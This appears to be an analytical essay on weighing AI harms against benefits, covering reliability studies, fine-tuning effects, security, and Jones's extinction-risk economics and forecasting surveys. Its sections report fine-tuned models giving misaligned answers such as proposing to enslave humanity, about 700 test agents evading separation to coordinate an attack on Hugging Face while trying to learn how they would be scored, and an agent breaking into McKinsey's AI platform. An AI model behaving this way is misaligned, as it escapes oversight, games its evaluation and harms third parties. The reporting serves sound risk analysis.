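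The best reply is that one repair also reaches every copy. A hospital group that discovers a common mistake among its nurses has to retrain all of them, while an AI developer can correct a model for everyone within hours. If a fault raised the failure chance in the million-task example from 0.001 to 0.01, it would cause about 25 additional failures a day. That adds up to roughly 170 if the developer repairs it after a week and 9,000 if nobody notices for a year. Shared software can therefore be safer than separate human workers when people spot a fault early and can undo the damage. Quick repair offers less protection against a fault that does its damage in an afternoon, and the repair, like any update, could introduce a new fault into every copy.

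### A record that goes out of date

Accident records describe the system that produced them. Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a model, and each completes 100,000 tasks without a harmful failure. By the 3/n rule, the million tasks give an upper limit of 3 failures per million on the average rate across the ten versions. The limit for the latest version alone is 30 per million, because only its own 100,000 tasks count unless there is reason to think the versions behave alike.

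Giving a model new tools can change the harm its mistakes cause, even if the model stays the same. If a model that can only write summaries misreads one invoice in 1,000, each mistake produces a wrong sentence. Once its owner lets it make payments, the same mistake sends money to the wrong account. The failure rate is unchanged, but the losses can't be estimated from the model's record of writing summaries.

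Moving a system to a new setting can be just as disruptive. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

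New evidence about AI also arrives quickly, which partly makes up for this. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, ten years for cars and 45 years for aircraft. They want insurers to test customers' systems repeatedly. That should work well for common failures, but a very rare failure would probably not appear before a new version replaced the system being tested.

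### Capability and reliability

A more capable system brings more benefit, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also fails less. The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made some of the agents' tools fail on purpose. They used 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

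The success rate alone isn't enough because it doesn't measure consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Suppose one agent always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, while another has an 80 percent chance of completing each task. Both succeed 80 percent of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. A company can avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it those two tasks, but the second agent could fail any of the ten.

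Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, even though accuracy rose much more. Reliability rose moderately on customer service tasks and barely on research tasks. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run, and some did worse when a task was simply reworded. But newer models' stated confidence matched their results better, and the most capable models broke the fewest rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1 percent.

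An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 on consistency, which weakens the consistency result. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time becomes more useful and less consistent. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The study also covered only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, so other agents might do better or worse.

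A model that is always right is also always consistent, so one objection is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but point out that current models are far from perfect. Developers also keep giving agents harder work, so the capability needed for reliability may keep rising.

METR's time horizons show how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to complete it dependably. METR's 2025 paper found that horizons at 80 percent success were roughly five times shorter than those at 50 percent. At that ratio, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, would have an 80 percent horizon of about 2.4 hours. Extending the same curve to 99 percent success gives about three and a half minutes, though this figure is very rough because it depends on the curve's shape far from the middle. Even so, a business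 that can tolerate only one failure in 100 can't plan around the 12-hour figure.

If the same curve keeps its shape, each doubling of the horizon cuts the odds of failure on a given task by about 45 percent. Three doublings, or about a year at the recent pace, would cut them sixfold. But if people give agents longer tasks as fast as the horizon grows, the failure rate stays the same and each failure can spoil more work. The ratio of harm to gain then depends on the length of the tasks people give a new model as well as on how good the model is.

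### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular job, can have effects far from that job, whereas any harm from changing a car's brakes will probably involve braking. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote such code more than 80 percent of the time, while the original rarely did, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026).

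Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of them about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. They call this emergent misalignment. Because they chose the questions, the 20 percent doesn't measure how often the model would give such answers in ordinary use. But someone who tested only the model's programming would have missed most of the change.

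The purpose of the training examples seems to matter. GPT-4o hardly misbehaved on other tasks when the requests in its training examples asked for flawed code for teaching. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, still misbehaved more than the original models when trained on such examples.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that the problem is not general. It found consistent misbehaviour in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 percent of task performance. Training more slowly, an option for customers who can't stop early, removed about three quarters of the misbehaviour with almost no downside. A company that checks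 its model during training can probably avoid most of the harm.

The two affected models were among the largest, though, and larger models showed stronger effects across the study. Larger models are also likely to bring the most benefit. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, early stopping eliminated the behaviour in one model but only suppressed it in another. Three other remedies made misbehaviour rarer, but certain prompts, some of them harmless, still triggered it. A company could apply such a remedy, find no misbehaviour in its usual tests, and still release a model that misbehaves when a customer happens to use one of those prompts.

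Measured rates of misalignment are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cut-off, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely, so they can't yet predict which tasks are safe to train for.

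### Attackers and defenders

Most benefits of AI come from typical use, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model looks for its worst case. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9 percent of the time, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the results are independent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Developers can block accounts that keep trying, but once one attacker finds wording that works and shares it, the next attacker may need only one attempt.

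The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, argue that refusals have a deeper limit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, because that depends on what the user does with the answer. A persuasive email could be marketing or an attempt to steal a password. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

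They also argue that AI helps defenders. Companies know their own software better than outsiders do and can search it for flaws before attackers do. Fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to make it fail, are a good precedent. They find flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, but they became mainly a tool for defence.

Defenders benefit from a fix only after they install it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Suppose a new model finds 40 flaws in a common program, the maker releases a fix after one month, and attackers get a similar model after three months. Customers who install the fix promptly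 are safer than before, but a hospital that takes a year to install it is exposed for about ten months.

AI could therefore improve security on average while making the least prepared organisations less secure. It makes sense to measure their security separately, for example by tracking how long hospitals take to install urgent fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend tracking the balance between attack and defence in each field instead of offensive ability alone. The argument from fuzzers is persuasive for large software companies, which have the staff to act on what the tools find. It applies much less to a small school, or to fields such as biology where nobody can send out a software update.

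### Seven hundred agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to count harm by AI agents. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI test agents took part. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

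An analyst could count this attack on one company as one incident, or as 700 because that many agents took part. Counting 700 incidents treats the agents as if each had decided alone, and neither count measures the damage.

Tests of single agents could also badly mispredict how a group will behave. Suppose they had shown that 1 agent in 1,000 would join an attack. If the agents acted independently, 1,200 of them would produce about one attacker on average, and 700 attackers would be practically impossible. Once agents can persuade or copy each other, exposure to the risk has to be measured partly by the number of groups. Running the same 1,200 agents in 100 separate groups of 12 would probably have made an attack on this scale much less likely.

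The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, so their behaviour is weak evidence about agents that book travel or write reports. But the harm occurred without any customer use, so an index of incidents per unit of use would count the attack with no matching increase in use. If testing and internal work cause much of the harm, a company's public usage figures are the wrong denominator, and analysts would need to know how many agents it runs internally and what those agents can access.

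A single agent can also affect many people. Trout and colleagues describe one that broke into an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey in two hours. The agent could then rewrite the instructions that governed the platform, which had more than 40,000 users. Counts of agents and of incidents would each record one, although a malicious intruder could have changed the advice that tens of thousands of people received.

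### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did. Electric power took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In an August 2024 survey, 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then.

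"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will probably spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Developers needed more than two decades to get self-driving cars onto public roads, because they had to prove each stage safe before expanding to the next. An organisation will similarly test an AI system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones, and would shut down a robot that stole paperclips because it had been told to get them quickly. If this is right, the symmetry assumption should hold fairly well for accidents, because people would use AI most where it had already proved reliable. Harms and gains would then grow together, slowly enough for regulators to respond.

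Narayanan and Kapoor think both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, not development. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because it happened during testing, before any organisation had decided to trust those agents with its work. One incident doesn't refute a forecast spanning decades, and their essay leaves out military AI and treats misuse separately. But the attack does suggest that customers' caution can't be the only protection. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they clarify that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw.

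David Manheim's reply, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, accepts the comparison but disputes that it is comforting. He estimates that the early harms of farming lasted about 10,000 years and those of industry about 100. His explanation is that some technologies, such as vaccines, help people directly, while others change who can organise labour, collect taxes or wage war, and these tend to help the powerful first. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that industrialisation brought harsh working conditions and inequality, and they consider similar harms from AI more important than catastrophic ones. They and Manheim therefore disagree mostly about how bad the transition will be.

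Manheim's evidence is thin. He added writing, metalworking and electronics to his list with a chatbot's help, and he admits that he asked it a leading question. The case for harm is also weaker for some of these technologies. Electricity, for instance, seems to have helped most households soon after they were connected. Manheim gives odds of 2 to 1, or about 67 percent, that if people reach a good future with superhuman AI by 2040, they will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for some period along the way, though he says he isn't very confident in this estimate.

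His examples raise a difficulty for the third part of the symmetry assumption, that gains can offset harms. RAND (2026) argues that AI's value will depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. That is a sensible way to compare totals, but the people harmed may not live to see the benefits. The ratio of harm to benefit also depends on when it is measured. Farming began by producing more food, and early factories began by producing jobs and cheaper goods, while much of the disease and exploitation came later. A ratio calculated in the first few years of either would have been misleadingly low.

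## How much catastrophic risk could the gains justify?

Later gains can make up for early harm only if people survive to receive them. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He supposed that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. In his model, society chooses how many years to run the AI.

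### Deriving the stopping point

Write g for the growth rate and δ for the yearly chance of extinction. After T years, income per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Survivors keep their new income forever, and being dead has a value of zero. If u(c) is the value of living for a year on income c, expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c)

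Running the AI for one more year brings a gain of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more dollar, and an expected loss of δ × u(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years' income.

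How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. If this is 1 (logarithmic utility), an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. In the table, today's income is set to 1, and the constants are chosen so that a year of life is worth 6 years' income today.

| | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 |
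|---|---|---|
| Value of living for a year, u(c) | 6 + ln c | 7 − 1/c |
| The same value in years of income | 6 + ln c | 7c − 1 |
| Income at which this reaches 10 | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of 10% growth needed | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4.4% |

The value of a year of life is now 6. With a risk aversion of 2, it can never exceed 7, so even unlimited income would add only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. With logarithmic utility, the value has no upper limit, so more growth can always justify more risk.

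Even with logarithmic utility, the case for running the AI for the full 40 years is weak. Expected welfare rises from 6 to 6.55 in the first 20 years, then only to 6.70 by year 40. Stopping after 20 years would keep 78 percent of the gain and reduce the chance of extinction from 33 to 18 percent.

### Changing the yearly risk

Jones calls his values for the yearly risk "completely made up". The same formulas give very different answers for other values:

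| Yearly chance of extinction | Years, aversion of 1 | Total risk | Years, aversion of 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the risk from AI is above about 1.7 percent a year (10% ÷ 6), society should never start running it, whatever its risk aversion. Below that level, a risk aversion of 2 gives a fairly stable answer, because the total risk worth taking never exceeds about 5.4 percent. Under logarithmic utility, strangely, a safer AI justifies a larger total risk. At 0.1 percent a year, society would run the AI for 940 years and multiply its income by a number with 41 digits. Nobody should take that calculation literally, and it is a good reason to distrust the 33 percent figure as well.

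### If AI also lengthens life

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, everyone dies at once with some probability, and otherwise growth rises to 10 percent or income becomes unlimited. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

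| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited income | 10% growth, life expectancy of 200 | Unlimited income, life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Unlimited income raises the value of a year from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if incomes otherwise stayed the same. But after discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of the increase in value anyway, so the acceptable risk is one in 14, or 7.1 percent.

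Longer life can justify accepting much more risk than economic growth can, because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 26 percent for doubling life expectancy with no extra growth. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical advances.

A doubled lifespan is a very optimistic assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that its panel expects rapid progress to add about 10 years to life expectancy. If life expectancy rises from 100 to 110 and growth rises to 10 percent, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 9 percent for an aversion of 2 and 6 percent for an aversion of 3.

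### Stopping and waiting

The first model assumes that society can switch the AI off, keep all the income it produced and face no further risk. That may be impossible if the economy has come to depend on AI, or if other countries keep running it. If society stops the growth after 4.5 years but the 1 percent annual risk continues for another 50 years, the total chance of extinction is 42 percent instead of 4.4 percent.

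The model also treats the risk as known. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. The average is 1 percent, so a society with a risk aversion of 2 would run the AI for roughly 4.5 years. If it first learned which figure was right, it would either run the AI indefinitely or never start, so it might be worth waiting a long time for research that could find this out.

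Jones leaves out the option to pause, though he notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds it. Its author later found an error in the code, and the corrected version shows that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, delaying it by ten years would cause extra deaths equal to about 5 percent of the population. If all deaths count equally, the delay is good for people alive now only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 5 percentage points. But if AI would add only 10 years to life expectancy, the extra deaths would equal about 0.9 percent of the population, and lowering the risk by one percentage point would be enough.

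Older people would bear most of the harm from a pause. An 80-year-old may not survive a ten-year pause, while a 20-year-old probably will and has many more years to lose in a catastrophe. They could disagree about whether to wait even if both judge their own interests correctly.

### Future generations

In the first model, the weight given to future generations doesn't affect how much risk the gains could justify. Extinction would remove the same future years that higher incomes would improve, so the weight applies equally to the loss and the gain.

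In Jones's second model, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited income from 7 to 3 percent (with a risk aversion of 2), because more is at stake. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Part of that rise comes from a population that grows faster forever. But even in a simpler example with a fixed number of births, someone who counts all future lives equally would accept a 50 percent risk to double every lifespan.

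That result assumes that the gamble is the only way to get the longer lives. If humanity could develop the same medicine safely a century later, nearly all future generations would live longer either way. The gamble would then benefit only the people who would otherwise die during the wait, and it would put everyone after them at risk. In that case, giving more weight to the future would strengthen the case for delay.

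### Who agreed to the gamble?

Jones's calculation uses the average American's income, but everyone faces the risk society takes, and people with different incomes should be willing to accept different amounts of it. With a risk aversion of 2 and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, someone with half the average income would want to run the AI for about 11 years, accepting an 11 percent chance of extinction, while someone with twice the average income would never want to start it.

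The gains may also be shared unevenly. If a person's own income would grow by only 5 percent a year, the right side of Jones's equation is 5, which is below 6. That person should oppose running the AI at all, even if the economy grows by 10 percent.

Jones raises a related concern in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. He says that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person, and people in poor countries more willing than those in rich ones. A vote could help settle how much risk to take, but future generations could not take part. A majority that voted to take the risk would also be imposing a chance of death on everyone who voted against it, and many people would reject that even if the expected gains were large.

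Governments already impose small risks without asking each person, for example when they raise a speed limit. Refusing AI also harms people who didn't agree to that choice, including patients who might have lived. It is therefore unreasonable to demand unanimous consent, but it doesn't follow that a few companies should decide for everyone.

Jones also points out that in his model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse. If they are right, all of these estimates of acceptable risk are too high.

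### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. At the usual American value of about $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, although Jones doubts this was the ideal amount.

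His main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of them, mostly when the risk was very small or hard to reduce.

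These amounts look too high for his own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years is about 1.6 years' income, or $88,000 per person at his figure of $56,000 a year for consumption. That spending reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to count ten years of spending in calculating the reduction in risk but only one year in calculating the cost.

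If the cost covers the whole decade and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend on safety is zero at a 1 percent risk and about 8 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so large spending could still be justified. The first safety measures may also be far more effective than his formula assumes, in which case some spending would be worthwhile even at a 1 percent risk.

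The example gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even without counting those generations. They warn that a democratic government can't use an argument based on all future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. An ordinary cost-benefit argument avoids that problem, but it needs a credible estimate of the risk.

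### Where could the probability come from?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so an analyst can't calculate a rate from past cases. One alternative is to ask people for their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Superforecasters are people who made accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The Institute's full panel includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

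The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Covid-19's recorded toll of about 7 million was less than 0.1 percent of humanity, so the threshold is more than 100 times as high. The median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe related to AI:

| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
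| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress means AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent if progress is rapid.

The 10 percent applies only if progress is rapid. An earlier survey of the panel produced a figure of 23 percent for the rapid scenario, but it asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge progress, not how likely rapid progress was. If the probability of rapid progress were 23 percent, and the risk were 2 percent otherwise, the overall risk would be about 4 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics objected to how it had described such answers, as the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

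An analyst also cannot put the experts' 10 percent directly into Jones's model, because the model concerns extinction and a catastrophe could kill as few as 10 percent of people. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe therefore means an expected loss of between 1 and 10 percent of humanity, depending on how severe the catastrophe would be. With a risk aversion of 2 and no increase in lifespan, Jones's acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. The expected loss exceeds that only if the average catastrophe would kill about half of humanity or more.

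The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for catastrophes, but it does give one for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 70 percent, experts at 62 percent and the public at 35 percent. In the institute's 2022 tournament, which used the same definition of catastrophe, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 2 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among experts. If superforecasters still hold similar views, they and the experts agree that AI will probably cause serious accidents but disagree about how likely one is to grow into a global catastrophe.

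The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from the 169 participants with the outcomes of 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, so their track records don't show which group is more reliable. Success at predicting the next three years is also weak evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented event decades away. People who worry about AI may be more likely to join an expert panel, which would raise the panel's median risk estimate.

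Discussion doesn't seem to narrow disagreements much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a debate between people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, and neither group moved far. The researchers expected that settling one of the most important short-term disagreements would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Much of the disagreement is about timing, since over the next 1,000 years the sceptics put the chance of severe harm to humanity at 30 percent and the worried group put it at 40 percent.

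Other surveys give higher numbers for looser definitions of catastrophe. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5 percent for each of 24 risks, even with practical safeguards. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 70 percent, but they clearly overlap. The list also includes inequality and unemployment, so "catastrophic" cannot always mean the death of a tenth of humanity.

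A forecaster can also start from a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the new one. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.1 percent per century on the risk of extinction from natural causes. That limit is reassuring about asteroids, but not about advanced technology, which existed in almost none of those centuries.

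Past technologies look more relevant. None has killed a tenth of humanity, and a standard estimate of the chance that the next one will do so is 1 ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of earlier cases without a disaster. The estimate is 8 percent if 10 past technologies were as important as AI might be, and 1 percent if 100 were. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's judgement about which technologies resemble AI.

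Someone who expects AI to surpass people at everything might choose a different reference class, such as encounters between a species and a more intelligent competitor, which often went badly for the weaker side. Any such record is also subject to survivorship bias, because a civilisation that destroyed itself would leave nobody to record it. We can use reference classes to question a forecast of 0.001 percent or 99 percent, but we can't use them to determine whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent.

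### Limits for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators and companies decide how much risk is acceptable before they know how dangerous a particular model is. The limit might be on how much a system raises the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. Developers would then trace how a model could lead to that damage and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Those abilities become capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards.

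Developers mostly skip the first step and set capability thresholds directly, like OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. Some laws use an even simpler trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act imposes additional duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Koessler and colleagues consider training computation a very poor measure of risk but easy to check early, so they would use it only to select models for closer examination.

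Companies rely on capability thresholds because they can test what a model can do. Risk also depends on how many people will try to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself, which no test of the model can measure. If a regulator set the limit at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe, the worried group in the debate would ban the technology and the sceptics would allow it. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions for now, but not to settle them automatically.

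A developer that sets capability thresholds by considering only whether a model could cause a disaster, and not how likely that is, may make them too strict. It may also allow far more risk from hacking than from biology without anyone noticing. A shared risk limit would reveal this mismatch, because both thresholds would have to keep expected deaths below the same number.

But a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different outside assessors estimate each step towards a disaster, or having regulators make their own estimates. Assessors working on separate steps would find it harder to aim for a particular overall estimate.

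A limit on added risk also needs a baseline to measure from. Suppose a regulator forbids any company from adding more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Five companies are about to release similar models, and any one of these models would give attackers everything they need, raising the chance by 1 percentage point. The first company to release would break the limit. But if companies may assume that their rivals will release anyway, each can claim that its own model adds almost nothing, and all five could pass. The regulator could prevent this by comparing the risk with a world in which none of the five models is available.
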